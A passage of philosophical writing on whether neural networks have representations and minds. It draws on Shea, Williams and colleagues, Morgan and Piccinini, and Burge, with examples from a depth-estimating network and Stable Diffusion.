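Unlike Lopes, Shea (2023) argues in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* that such networks have representations. These are patterns of activity across a layer, not the activity of single units. Every unit follows the same rule, adding up its weighted inputs and passing on the result, whether the picture shows a train or a cherry. Only the patterns relate to what the network was trained to do, which is to map some regions of the space of possible images to "train" and others to "cherry". Shea calls this processing content-specific, because how the network treats trains has little bearing on how it should treat cherries, and contrasts it with processing that applies one principle to any content. He thinks that human concepts connect the two kinds of processing, so he agrees with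 Lopes that a basic network lacks something that people have.

However, looking at patterns instead of single units doesn't make the content more definite. If the training task is to attach the labels people use, "image that people label 'dog'" is still a candidate for what the pattern represents. By contrast, training a robot on the results of its grasps could favour a state that separates a dog from a fur-covered cushion, because the two feel different and behave differently when the gripper closes.

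It may also be unclear which representational vehicles a network has. One popular method breaks a network's activity into a list of simple features, but the length of the list and the fineness of the features depend on the researchers' settings. Williams and colleagues deny that there has to be one true list. Biologists study both cells and organs without asking which are the real parts of an animal, and researchers who want to control a network may need to divide it differently from those who want to predict its behavior. This seems right, and it doesn't make the parts imaginary. But a report that a network contains a representation of fur, or of dog fur, may partly reflect how finely the researchers chose to divide the network's activity.

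### Plants can pass too

Even if a network passed every test in this section, and we had good reason to say that its state represents distance, we could not conclude that the network has a mind. In *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, Morgan and Piccinini (2017) defend the view that mechanisms in our brains really represent things, against critics who say that neuroscientists use the word too loosely. But they add that mindless systems such as plants have representations in the same sense. In their view, theories that rely only on information and biological function apply to too many things unless they also specify the role a state must play to be a representation. Even a theory that does this leaves open what kind of representation only minds have.

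Burge would say that a plant merely registers light without representing it. This doesn't help someone who wants to infer a mind from probes and interventions, because if a plant's states can carry information and guide behaviour without representing anything, a network's states may do the same. Rejecting Burge's view doesn't help either, since if plants do represent light, representation is not enough for a mind.

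Morgan and Piccinini think neuroscientists should look for the specific representations that explain the puzzling features of mental states, including how they can be about things that don't exist. For example, someone may travel to Graceland because she wants to meet Elvis, who is dead. The depth direction in Sanghavi's network varies only with the photograph the network has just received, so it is not much like her desire. Stable Diffusion's states are a little more like it, because they help lay out a hotel room that nobody ever built, but the program does nothing with the room except draw it.
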